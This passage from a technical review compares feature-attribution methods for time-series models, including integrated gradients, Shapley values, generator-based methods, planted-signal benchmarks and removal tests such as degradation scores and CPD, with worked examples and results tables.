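| ShapTime (Shapley values over time) | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

According to the preprint's abstract, existing methods, including gradients, confuse direct and mediated effects. In the preprint's own results, ShapTime failed this test but the gradient methods passed, giving x1 a score of zero under f1 and a clearly positive score under f2. The zero is expected because f1 doesn't contain x1, so its derivative with respect to x1 is zero however autocorrelated the data are.

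The gradient of f3 with respect to x1 is −γδ, which is not zero. The published figures fit γ = δ = 0.5. With those values and β = 1, a real series might have x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and f1 and f3 would both forecast 1. If x1 alone fell to 0, f1 would still forecast 1 but f3 would forecast 1.5. No real series contains x1 = 0 with x2 = 1, so the preprint counts the nonzero scores as errors.

With a zero baseline, every point on the integrated gradients path has the form (2α, α), which satisfies x2 = 0.5·x1, so the whole path runs through possible data. The unrealistic comparison comes from the derivative with respect to x1, which measures how the output would change if x1 changed and x2 did not. A better baseline or a more careful path can't remove that comparison.

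### Generators that fill in removed readings

FIT and WinIT avoid unrealistic comparisons by training a second model, a generator, to replace a removed reading with a plausible one. According to the preprint, FIT measures how much this replacement shifts the forecast's probability distribution, and WinIT adds up these shifts over a window of later predictions to catch delayed effects. Dynamask, which has no generator, learns a mask and replaces the masked readings with a smoothed version of the series.

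FIT, WinIT and Dynamask all gave x1 an attribution score of zero under f3, as desired. But FIT and WinIT also gave it zero under f2, which does use x1, and Dynamask gave it a score close to zero. The preprint still describes these methods as the most promising starting point and expresses hope for better generators.

A better generator would not help when readings determine one another. If x2 always equals 0.5·x1, a perfect generator that is given x2 will replace x1 with the value it already had, so the forecast stays the same for any model. The same happens when the generator replaces x2, so both readings score zero even when the forecast depends entirely on them. Neighbouring coolant readings come close to this case.

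The preprint's formal criterion has the same consequence. It links a reading to the forecast only if the reading still affects the forecast's distribution once all other readings are known. In the second scenario, x1 determines x2 and therefore the forecast, so x2 should lose its link as well. But the preprint removes only the link from x1.

### True to the model or true to the data

One reply to the second scenario is that f1 and f3 are different functions, and a method meant to describe a model should report a dependence the model contains, even if the data never exercise it. If the sensor behind x1 starts to read 1 unit too high, f1's forecast stays the same and f3's falls by 0.25, which an engineer would want to know before the sensor fails.

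The preprint's side has a good argument too. Someone could choose any value of γ, and so give x1 any score they liked, without changing a single forecast on real data. The training data can't determine γ either. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights on the same series would arrive at neither f1 nor f3 but at

f4 = 0.4·x1 + 0.2·x2

which again makes the same forecasts. The attributions may then reflect an accident of training, and a forecaster who wants to understand the weather or an engine has little use for them.

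Researchers on Shapley values have had the same disagreement about how to fill in absent features. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour marginal removal for almost all uses, because conditional removal treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, where they find that marginal removal evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data and can give correlated features implausibly large attributions.

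For x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, with series that average zero, the competing answers are:

| Method | f1 (x1, x2) | f3 (x1, x2) | f4 (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, marginal Shapley values | 0, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Perfect generator, one reading removed at a time | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the first row distinguishes the models. The second row correctly shows that either reading alone is enough to predict the outcome, which is a fact about the data.

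Chen and colleagues tested both aims. They first trained a model of loan defaults and had hypothetical applicants change their highest-ranked features to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones, because changing a feature that the model ignores does not affect its prediction. For the second test, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional values, applied to a regression that keeps only a few features, recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did.

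They also recovered the genes by fitting a regression that spreads its weight over correlated features and explaining it with marginal values. This worked about as well as computing conditional values for the first model. Fitting the regression took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore train a model that uses all the correlated features and then explain that model faithfully.

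*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) likewise notes that conditional Shapley values have the disadvantage of being harder to estimate than marginal ones. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value so that one explanation covers both the model and the dependencies between features.

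Since the dispute disappears for independent inputs, Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent factors. For the two readings, these could be x1 and the surprise e = x2 − 0.5·x1, the part of x2 that x1 does not predict. The models become

f1 = 0.5·x1 + e

f3 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·e

f4 = 0.5·x1 + 0.2·e

On real data the surprise e is always zero, so integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value give x1 a score of 1 and e a score of 0 under all three models. The plain gradients for e (1, 1.5 and 0.2) still show how differently the models would respond if the relation between the readings no longer held. However, the new scores no longer show which sensor a model uses, since x1 gets the full score even for f1, which forecasts from x2 alone.

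## Tests on data with known informative cells

The forecasting models f1, f3 and f4 were simple enough for us to see which readings they used. With a trained network, researchers can at least control where the class information is in the data. In a planted-signal test, the experimenter puts a signal into chosen cells, trains a classifier, and checks whether an attribution method gives those cells the highest scores. In some tests, experts mark the informative parts of real recordings instead.

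### How the test works

Research groups have usually written their own software to generate such data. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, offers a shared Python package for the job. It builds each series as

series = background + feature

where the feature is zero outside one window of time, and it stores the window's position. In the package's worked example, every series has 100 steps of Gaussian noise. One class contains a single bump and the other a short wave, each 30 steps long and at a random position.

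To score a map, the software ranks the time steps by attribution and works down the ranking. At each point, precision is the share of the steps so far that lie inside the window, and recall is the share of the window found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking scores about the share of steps that are informative, which is 0.3 in the example. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* therefore uses

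rescaled area = (area − informative share) / (1 − informative share)

so that a random ranking scores about 0 whatever the window's length. Baer's package can do this too, and has simpler measures, such as whether the single highest score falls inside the window. Baer reports no results for any attribution method.

### When the model uses other cells

According to Baer, researchers commonly assume that if the planted feature is the only class information in the data, an accurate model probably relies on it. Even a model that does rely on the feature may need very little of it.

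In most datasets of the 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, the classes differ by the same shift of 1 up or down as in the 2019 planted boxes. If the background is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single informative cell is enough to classify 84% of the series correctly, and the average of nine is enough for 99.9%. The larger planted boxes contain more than 875 cells, so a classifier could reach 99.9% accuracy while ignoring almost 99% of them. A faithful attribution would give the ignored cells zero and therefore fail the test.

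A model could also use too many cells, for example by adding up all 2,500 in the grid. A box of 875 cells moves the total by 875, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 50, so this model is almost never wrong. With a zero baseline, the integrated gradients of each cell equal its reading, and many noise readings are as large as the informative ones. Only about 44% of the total absolute attribution would fall inside the box, which covers 35% of the grid, so the map would score little better than chance even though it describes the model perfectly. Trained networks presumably fall between these two extremes.

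Baer also warns of shortcuts, which are unintended differences between the classes that arise when the data is generated. One dataset in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur* may contain such a shortcut. Its series have 150 steps, and the wave lasts 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. If the researchers standardised each series separately, the background noise has a standard deviation of about 0.85 in one class and 0.75 in the other, so even noise far from the wave helps to identify the class.

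The same dataset has a second problem. A 30-step wave looks like part of a 60-step wave until it stops, so a network can recognise the short wave by the noise around it, which the mask marks as uninformative.

### Seventy synthetic datasets

Ismail and colleagues used grids of 50 time steps and 50 channels. They arranged the informative cells in ten ways and generated the background in seven, giving 70 datasets. The arrangements include a box in the middle of the grid, a box that moves from series to series, a few channels that are informative at most time steps, and a few time steps at which most channels are informative. In two arrangements, the class depends on the signal's position rather than its sign. The backgrounds range from pure noise to strongly autocorrelated series.

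They trained four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. The main results cover only networks that classified more than 95% of the series correctly. They applied ten attribution methods to these networks:

- six that use gradients or a modified backward pass (plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP)
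- three that replace or shuffle parts of the input (feature occlusion, ablation and permutation)
- Shapley value sampling

As a control, they took the scores of a randomly chosen method and shuffled them to get a random ranking.

Ismail and colleagues tested which cells the models relied on by replacing the top-ranked cells with fresh background and measuring accuracy again. At each stage, they replaced enough cells to make up a fixed share of the total attribution, rather than a fixed number of cells, because scores fell exponentially down the ranking. They also calculated precision and recall at each stage, weighting each cell by its score. Fresh background is more realistic than zeros, but the training data contained no half-erased boxes.

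Precision and recall depended more on the architecture than on the attribution method, and no method was clearly better than the others. On the LSTM, removing the highest-ranked cells lowered accuracy about as much as removing cells in random order, whichever method ranked them.

Fading gradients can't fully explain the LSTM result, because methods that don't use gradients show it too. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since altering one of hundreds of interchangeable input cells barely changes the model's output.

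The methods that produced the steepest falls in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall was also a poor indicator of a good map.

### Right time steps, wrong channels

The methods usually found the informative time steps but did not separate the informative channels from the rest. When one channel at a time step had a high score, nearly all the others did too. Recall across channels was therefore very high and precision very low.

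Ismail and colleagues conclude in their benchmark paper that most methods identify informative time steps, and they build their remedy on that. The main exception is the plain LSTM. The paper's abstract can be misread as saying that the methods fail mainly along time, because it states that they fail to identify "feature importance over time".

They also tested handwritten digits, treating one axis of the image as time. Each digit becomes a series of 28 steps with 28 channels, and the same pixels can be rearranged into 392 steps with two channels or 784 steps with one. With a temporal convolutional network, the single-channel series gave readable saliency maps, while the maps for the other two versions were harder to interpret. The single-channel series was 28 times as long as the original, so length alone didn't make the maps unreadable. However, they compared the maps by eye, and convolutional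 networks are less prone to vanishing saliency than LSTMs.

Ismail and colleagues leave the mechanism as an open question. Part of the explanation may be that the networks respond to channels that contain only noise in a given sample. When the box moves, any channel can be informative, so the network has to use them all. Its gradient may then correctly be as large for a noise channel as for an informative one, because raising either reading would change the score. This explanation works less well for a fixed box, where the network could learn to ignore the channels that never carry a signal.

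### Temporal saliency rescaling

The remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and channels separately. It works on top of any attribution method:

1. Calculate the ordinary attribution map.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recalculate the map, and add up the absolute changes in all its cells. The total is that step's time relevance. Repeat for every time step.
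3. At each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, do the same for one channel at a time to get its feature relevance. Channels at the other steps get zero.
4. Multiply the time relevance by the feature relevance to get each cell's final score.

(The published pseudocode is ambiguous about step 3. Its comment describes masking the channel at one time step, but its formula masks the channel throughout.)

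Because the method adds up changes across the whole map, an early reading with almost no gradient can still get a high score if removing it changes the scores of later readings. Treating the two readings of the switch model as two steps of one channel gives these values:

| Underlying method | Original scores (x1, x2) | Time relevance (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0009, 0.9999 | 6.0, 0.0009 |
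| Integrated gradients | 0.139, 0.861 | 1.0, 1.0 |

With plain gradients, rescaling recovers the early reading, x1, but misses the late one, x2. Removing x1 turns the switch off, which changes both gradients a lot, while removing x2 hardly changes either. With integrated gradients, removing either reading reduces the whole attribution map to zero, so both get the same relevance.

Rescaled plain gradients would still miss the fault trace that flipped the latch from −0.96 to 0.96. The slope of tanh is the same at both resting values, so removing the trace barely changes the gradients at late steps.

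For T time steps and N channels, the method needs about

T + T · (1 − α) · N

attribution maps, where α is the share of time steps that fall below the threshold. For a Twingo recording, this is 2,700 maps if no step is skipped and 540 if 90% are. With 50-step integrated gradients as the underlying method, 540 maps take 27,000 backward passes.

A faster variant scores each time step and each channel only once, so it needs T + N = 308 maps. However, its scores don't show which channel mattered at which time. If throttle position mattered at second 20 and coolant temperature at second 280, it would also give high scores to throttle position at second 280 and coolant temperature at second 20.

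Ismail and colleagues tested rescaled plain gradients on a temporal convolutional network. In the table, a lower area under the accuracy curve means that accuracy fell faster as they removed the top-ranked cells:

| Method | Middle box: precision-recall area | Middle box: accuracy area | Moving box: precision-recall area | Moving box: accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
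| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| Rescaled plain gradient | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

Rescaling increased the area under the precision-recall curve for plain gradients by about a fifth for the middle box and by half for the moving one, but the scores are still low. The published comparison omits the random ranking, but if these are the normal-sized boxes, more than 35% of the cells are informative, so a random ranking would have a precision of about 0.35. Rescaling also improved the maps of most other methods, but not those of SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP.

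### Newer tests by the inventors of rival methods

Gradient methods did better in a test from January 2026. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, were testing their own classifier, which adds up contributions from short windows of the series before a final linear layer. An analyst can therefore trace each class score back to the windows. They used four planted datasets:

- **FreqSum** has 500 steps and 6 channels. Two channels each contain a 100-step wave, and the class depends on whether their frequencies add up to more than 60.
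- **SeqComb-UV** has 200 steps and one channel, which contains two separate rising or falling stretches. Their combination determines the class.
- **SeqComb-MV** is the same task with 4 channels.
- **LowVar** has 200 steps and 2 channels. The class depends on a stretch of unusually low variance in one channel.

They scored time steps rather than cells, so their test can't detect confusion between channels. The areas under the precision-recall curve were:

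| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT beat the random ranking on all four datasets. FreqSum and the two SeqComb tasks require the network to combine separate parts of the series, so these methods can find at least some of the evidence when it is spread out. Unlike in the 2020 benchmark, the choice of method mattered. On the rescaled measure, DeepLIFT scored between 0.40 and 0.50, and integrated gradients between 0.17 and 0.71. Integrated gradients' high score on LowVar also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

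TimeSliver's lead is harder to interpret because Pandey and colleagues applied the gradient methods to a convolutional network, while TimeSliver's attributions were for its own predictions. Both models classified at least 93% of the series correctly, but they may have used different parts of the signal. If the convolutional network used only half of each rising stretch, a faithful map would mark only that half and score lower.

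Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, also tested their own classifier, which adds up contributions from short patches. Their synthetic series have 128 steps, 4 channels and three classes, with one or two 16-step patterns that identify the class. Two datasets also contain a weak shift in the last channel that depends on the class, but the mask leaves it out. The other two contain conspicuous distractors that have nothing to do with the class. The areas under the precision-recall curve were:

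| Method | One pattern, unmarked shift | Two patterns, unmarked shift | Two patterns, one distractor | Two patterns, three distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.199 | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.396 |
| Plain gradient | 0.148 | 0.317 | 0.512 | 0.492 |
| Gradient times input | 0.165 | 0.348 | 0.573 | 0.552 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.348 | 0.573 | 0.552 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.458 | 0.734 | 0.657 |
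| AnchorMoE | 0.584 | 0.643 | 0.799 | 0.746 |

Plain gradients and gradient times input fell below the random ranking only on the datasets with the unmarked shift. Xie and colleagues regard this as a failure to find the patterns. But the shift reveals the class, so a network could use it, and a faithful map would then score lower for marking it. On the two datasets without the unmarked shift, every gradient method beat the random ranking, and integrated gradients came fairly close to AnchorMoE.

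DeepLIFT and gradient times input have identical scores to three decimal places on all four datasets. The two methods can give the same results in some ReLU networks with a zero baseline, but the software may also never have applied DeepLIFT's own rules.

### Heartbeats marked by cardiologists

Real recordings avoid the artificiality of planted boxes, but experts can only mark the parts that matter to them. In *GRAIL* (October 2026; unrelated to the paper of the same name on language-model reasoning), Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues tested their own method on heartbeats in which cardiologists had marked the P wave, the tall QRS spike and the T wave. The method treats each marked region as a player in a Shapley-style calculation, and a generator replaces absent regions with plausible new ones.

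For the comparison with gradient methods, they removed regions and correlated each region's attributed importance with the change in the model's output. They did this once with the realistic generator and once with a cruder replacement. All the classifiers were convolutional networks. A correlation of 1 is perfect:

| Method | Synthetic: realistic | Synthetic: crude | Heartbeats: realistic | Heartbeats: crude |
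|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |
| Gradient times input | −0.293 | 0.530 | 0.427 | 0.266 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |

On the synthetic data, integrated gradients had the best score of all 13 methods with the crude replacement but a negative score with the realistic generator. GRAIL did the reverse. Each method therefore did well when the test removed regions in much the same way as the method does. The paper states that GRAIL still wins on real data with the crude replacement, but in its own results integrated gradients and KernelSHAP both scored higher on heartbeats.

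*GRAIL* also includes a clear case in which the experts' marks are the wrong standard for judging attributions. Cardiologists diagnose left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, mainly from the voltage of the QRS spike, but the classifier for this condition also received the patient's age and sex. When the method could also attribute the prediction to these inputs, age ranked first in 62.5% of 40 recordings, and the share in which QRS ranked first fell from 57.5% to 32.5%.

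The classifier did use age. Changing only the age to a typical value moved the log-odds of the diagnosis by 1.15 on average. Scoring explanations by their agreement with the cardiologists would therefore have given the more accurate explanation a lower score. In another condition, premature ventricular contractions, the abnormality is in the shape of the QRS spike, and QRS ranked first in 31 of 40 beats.

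### Distance from the output

None of these tests varies only the distance between the signal and the output. Ismail and colleagues moved the box in some of their 2020 datasets but didn't report scores by position. Pandey and colleagues also placed their signals at various points but didn't report separate scores for near and far ones. The 2019 study by Ismail and colleagues comes closest, with early, middle and late boxes, but the plain LSTM never learned the early box.

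Pandey and colleagues built a dataset with strong long-range dependencies, but they used it only to measure classification accuracy. Each series has 100 steps. To label each series, they multiply the first reading by the last, the second by the second-to-last and so on, then take the sign of the sum of these products as the class. Noise grows towards both ends of the series, so about two thirds of the sum's variance comes from pairs that are at least 81 steps apart.

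For an attribution test on this data to be informative, the networks would first have to learn the task better. Balanced accuracy was only 73% for the LSTM, 68% for the transformer and 76% for TimeSliver.

Baer's package could generate an easier version by moving a single feature in stages from the start of the series to the end. At each position, researchers would need to check that the network still classifies well and that its accuracy falls when newly generated background replaces the feature. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the attribution weakened because the method missed the feature or because the network no longer retained it.

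## Tests that remove what the method marks as important

Most real recordings have no marked cells to compare a heat map with, but a removal test works without them. The experimenter masks the cells that a method scores highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the output changes more than it does when the same number of random cells are masked, the method has probably found cells that the model uses.

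Jang and colleagues argue for measuring the model's own class probability rather than its accuracy. If a model relies on a spurious cell, masking that cell can make the model more accurate, and an accuracy score would then count against a method that had correctly found the cell.

### Masking from the top and from the bottom

Many studies run the test in both directions, once from the highest-ranked cell down and once from the lowest-ranked cell up. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, combine the two in a degradation score:

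degradation score = (1/m) · Σ [p(i lowest cells masked) − p(i highest cells masked)]

Here p is the class probability and i runs from 1 to m. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a random ranking gets about 0.

Masking from the top and masking from the bottom detect different mistakes. Suppose the switch model receives ten readings and ignores eight of them, and treat its output as a probability. A perfect map ranks x1 and x2 first. A flawed map ranks x2 first and the early reading x1 last. Masking from the top brings the output to zero after one cell under both maps, so it can't distinguish them. Masking from the bottom leaves the output at 1 for eight cells under the perfect map, but brings it to zero after one cell under the flawed map. With m = 10, the degradation score is 0.8 for the perfect map and 0 for the flawed one.

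The opposite holds for a detector that needs only one of two fault traces. If a map ranks one trace first and the other last, masking from the bottom makes the map look perfect, because the output survives until the last cell is masked. Masking from the top reveals the mistake, because the output should drop at the second cell but doesn't. However, a test that masks only from the top can fail to show that the map overlooked an early reading that acts through a gate.

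### Masked recordings the model has never seen

A recording with masked cells is unlike the training data, so the output may change for that reason rather than because information was lost. One older remedy is to mask the top-ranked cells in the training data too and train a new network. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the new network may use different cells from the old one, in which case the test would measure how redundant the data are.

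Their own remedy is to train the network on masked recordings from the start. In each training batch, they replace a random share of the recording, up to 80%, with Gaussian noise in blocks of one to seven steps. The removal test then uses the same noise. They measure

relative drop = (p(original) − p(masked)) / p(original)

and plot it against the share of cells masked. The area under this curve is the score for masking from the top. Their software for the whole procedure is called InterpretTime.

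They tested six methods on a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer. The data were recordings from a car subsystem (FordA), heartbeats, and the synthetic task later used in the TimeSliver tests as FreqSum. Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Integrated gradients beat the random ranking in all nine. On the synthetic task, its area was 0.480 with the LSTM, against 0.302 for the random ranking, and 0.929 with the transformer, against 0.407. KernelSHAP did worse than the random ranking in four of the nine.

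Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the scores are proportional to the effect of masking. For example, masking a cell with 10% of the positive attribution should cause 10% of the total drop. None of the methods met this standard, and the researchers conclude that the scores work better as a ranking than as proportions. Interactions between inputs would be enough to cause such a mismatch. In the switch model, masking either reading causes the whole drop, however a method divides the credit between them.

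Training with noise only partly solves the problem, because the training noise falls in short, random blocks, whereas the test can erase an entire 100-step wave that the method marked. The results also come from networks trained with noise, which may use different cells from networks trained normally.

### A second look at InterpretTime

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, repeated the evaluation on networks trained normally. As noise replaced more of the synthetic recordings, all four classifiers eventually predicted the same class for every recording. The methods' scores were almost equal, and they did not reproduce the original results.

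This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because they left out the noisy training, which is meant to prevent this problem. They left it out because an evaluation that requires special training can't be applied to an already trained classifier.

Their alternative replaces masked cells in six ways (zeros, two kinds of average and three kinds of noise) and averages the results. They drop any replacement under which attributions do not beat a random ranking by at least 15%. This discards the cases in which attributions fail, so the averaged scores are probably too favourable to attribution in general.

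They also let methods that alter the input assign scores to chunks of consecutive steps instead of single cells. Feature ablation, one of these methods, scores a cell by how much the output changes when that cell alone is replaced. The table shows the areas for masking from the top on the synthetic task, on accelerometer recordings of jumps, and on body positions during a shoulder exercise. ConvTran is a transformer, and ResNet is a convolutional network.

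| Data and network | Random, single cells | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling, single cells | Shapley sampling, chunks | Feature ablation, single cells | Feature ablation, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ConvTran | 0.433 | 0.460 | 0.468 | 0.597 | 0.619 | 0.594 |
| Synthetic, ResNet | 0.321 | 0.586 | 0.466 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.582 |
| Jumps, ConvTran | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.777 | 0.741 | 0.615 | 0.677 |
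| Jumps, ResNet | 0.365 | 0.574 | 0.648 | 0.634 | 0.531 | 0.577 |
| Exercise, ConvTran | 0.402 | 0.699 | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| Exercise, ResNet | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.641 | 0.534 | 0.500 |

Serramazza and colleagues conclude that SHAP (their name for Shapley value sampling) and feature ablation outperform gradient methods. The table supports this for Shapley value sampling, which beat integrated gradients in five of six rows even on single cells, but hardly supports it for feature ablation. On the real recordings, feature ablation lost to integrated gradients in all four rows when it scored single cells, and when it scored chunks it won two of them by 0.003 or less.

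The gradient methods were not tested with chunks, although summing integrated gradients within each chunk would have taken almost no extra computation. The columns with and without chunks are also not quite on the same scale. For ResNet on the synthetic task, the area for the random ranking fell from 0.321 to 0.172 when it ranked chunks.

Shapley value sampling also took far longer. On the synthetic task with ConvTran, it took 6.3 hours for single cells and about seven minutes for chunks, while integrated gradients took 15.5 seconds.

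They also report that a simple linear classifier reached 94.9% accuracy on the heartbeat task used by Turbé and colleagues, even though it treats the readings as an unordered table. The four time series classifiers did about as well (93.1% to 96.7%). Each recording in the dataset is an average beat centred on its tall spike, so the same reading always falls at the same step. Results on this task are therefore weak evidence of how attribution methods handle temporal structure.

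### Positive and negative cells that cancel

Suppose a reading at second 20 raises the probability of a fault by 0.3 and a reading at second 100 lowers it by 0.3. A method that ranks these two readings first is correct. But if the experimenter masks both together, the probability does not change, so the method appears to have failed. A worse method that marks a few readings with weak effects in the same direction would get a better result.

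Jang and colleagues therefore mask cells one at a time and add up the changes. Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

CPD = Σ ‖F(x with k top cells masked) − F(x with k + 1 top cells masked)‖₁

where k runs from 0 to K − 1, F is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. In the example, the probability of a fault moves by 0.3 twice. The probability of "no fault" moves by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so CPD is 1.2. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum for the lowest-ranked cells, where a good method should get a small value.

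An experiment by Jang and colleagues shows how much cancellation mattered in the older tests. They used a small recurrent network to predict whether patients would die, based on 48-hour hospital records from MIMIC-III. They masked the top 10% of cells together and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Ranking cells by the absolute value of integrated gradients left 97.4% of predictions unchanged, while ranking them by signed value, which puts positive cells first, left only 85.5% unchanged. The signed ranking beat all the newer methods in the comparison, the best of which left 93.0% unchanged.

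Changing the test reverses the ranking of the methods. Extrmask learns a mask and replacement values, ContraLSP learns sparse masks by contrasting recordings, and TimeX++ trains a second, more interpretable model to imitate the first. TIMING is the variant of integrated gradients that keeps random stretches of the recording intact.

| Method | CPD, top 50 cells (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged, top 20% masked together (lower is better) | Fall in class probability, top 20% masked together (higher is better) |
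|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% | 0.001 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.327 | 97.5% | 0.006 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 93.2% | 0.234 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 97.4% | 0.000 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 98.7% | −0.009 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% | 0.127 |

Jang and colleagues consider CPD the fairer measure. They found that Extrmask and ContraLSP tend to give a score of zero to cells that count against the prediction, and that masking these supposedly unimportant cells changed the output considerably. The evidence favours them on this point, because a cell that lowers the predicted probability of death is part of what the model uses.

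CPD has weaknesses too. It counts every change in the output, including abrupt changes that occur because masked recordings are unnatural and the network was not trained on them. Jang and colleagues warn that a method could also inflate its CPD by alternating positive and negative cells, so they forbid using signs to order the cells. They report no result for a random ranking, so it is unclear whether ContraLSP's 0.013 is above chance. The tests also differ in scope, since 50 cells are about 3% of the grid.

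Integrated gradients also scored higher than the three newer methods on networks that were not recurrent. Its CPD was 0.925 with a convolutional network, against 0.480 for the best of the three, and 0.103 against 0.052 with a transformer. But masking the top 20% of cells together changed 42% of the convolutional network's predictions when the cells were ranked by ContraLSP, and only 9.5% when they were ranked by integrated gradients. Someone who wants the smallest set of readings that would overturn a prediction might reasonably prefer this older kind of test.

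### Classes that masking cannot touch

If a Twingo classifier answers "no fault" unless it finds a fault trace, masking the trace in a faulty drive can change its answer. A fault-free drive has no trace to mask, so the classifier still answers "no fault" whichever cells the experimenter masks. The degradation score for the "no fault" class is then zero, even for a perfect attribution map.

Baer and colleagues looked for such differences in four datasets of up to 500 time steps, using two convolutional networks and five attribution methods. They propose subtracting a penalty from the average degradation score. For two classes, it is half the difference between the classes' scores:

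adjusted score = average score − ½ · |score of class 1 − score of class 0|

If both classes have equally many recordings, this formula simply returns the lower of the two scores.

Integrated gradients, tested on FordA with the network InceptionTime and zeros as the replacement, had an average score of 0.173 but an adjusted score of 0.000. The method's apparent success therefore came entirely from one class, which must have scored about 0.35 while the other scored zero. On FordB, a related dataset, the same combination had an average score of 0.091 and an adjusted score of 0.013.

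The penalty shows the imbalance, but it lowers the attribution method's score for something that may be a property of the classifier. If a network treats one class as its default answer, there may be nothing for any method to find in inputs of that class. Reporting the two scores side by side would be more informative.

The value that replaces a masked cell can also determine whether a method passes. Baer and colleagues scored the same integrated gradients maps of a ResNet on Wafer, a chip-manufacturing dataset, with several replacements. The average score was 0.198 when they replaced each cell with a local average and −0.105 when they used Gaussian noise. On FordB with InceptionTime, they tried constant replacements from −2 to 2. The adjusted score of integrated gradients ranged from −0.063 with a replacement of −1 to 0.022 with a replacement of 0.5.

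A follow-up by the same group, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, ran removal tests and planted-signal tests on the same maps. In each of eight synthetic datasets, the two classes contained the same kind of pattern, but in class 1 it was twice as strong or twice as long. Maps for class 1 scored better on the planted-signal test in seven datasets, while maps for class 0 scored better on the removal test in six.

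The two kinds of score sometimes disagreed sharply. For integrated gradients on short pulses with a ResNet, the class with the weaker pulse had a degradation score of 0.712, and the class with the stronger pulse had −0.026. On the rescaled precision-recall measure, where 0 is chance, they scored 0.188 and 0.284 respectively. Within single classes, the correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

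Either test could be at fault. The planted-signal test requires a map to cover the whole pattern, though a network may need only its edges. The removal test masked as many steps as the pattern had, so for the longer patterns it masked 60 steps in one class and 30 in the other. The correlations do rule out using one test as a substitute for the other.

### Hospital records with nine model and task pairs

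Fan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of hospital records, for three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They trained three networks for each task. StageNet is recurrent, StageAttn adds an attention layer to it, and the third is a transformer. They combined two removal scores:

score = comprehensiveness · (1 − sufficiency)

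Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after masking the features that a method marks as relevant, and sufficiency is the drop after masking the features it marks as irrelevant.

| Method | Pairs in which it beat a random ranking | Pairs in which it beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
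| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, so it works only on the two networks with attention. It was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

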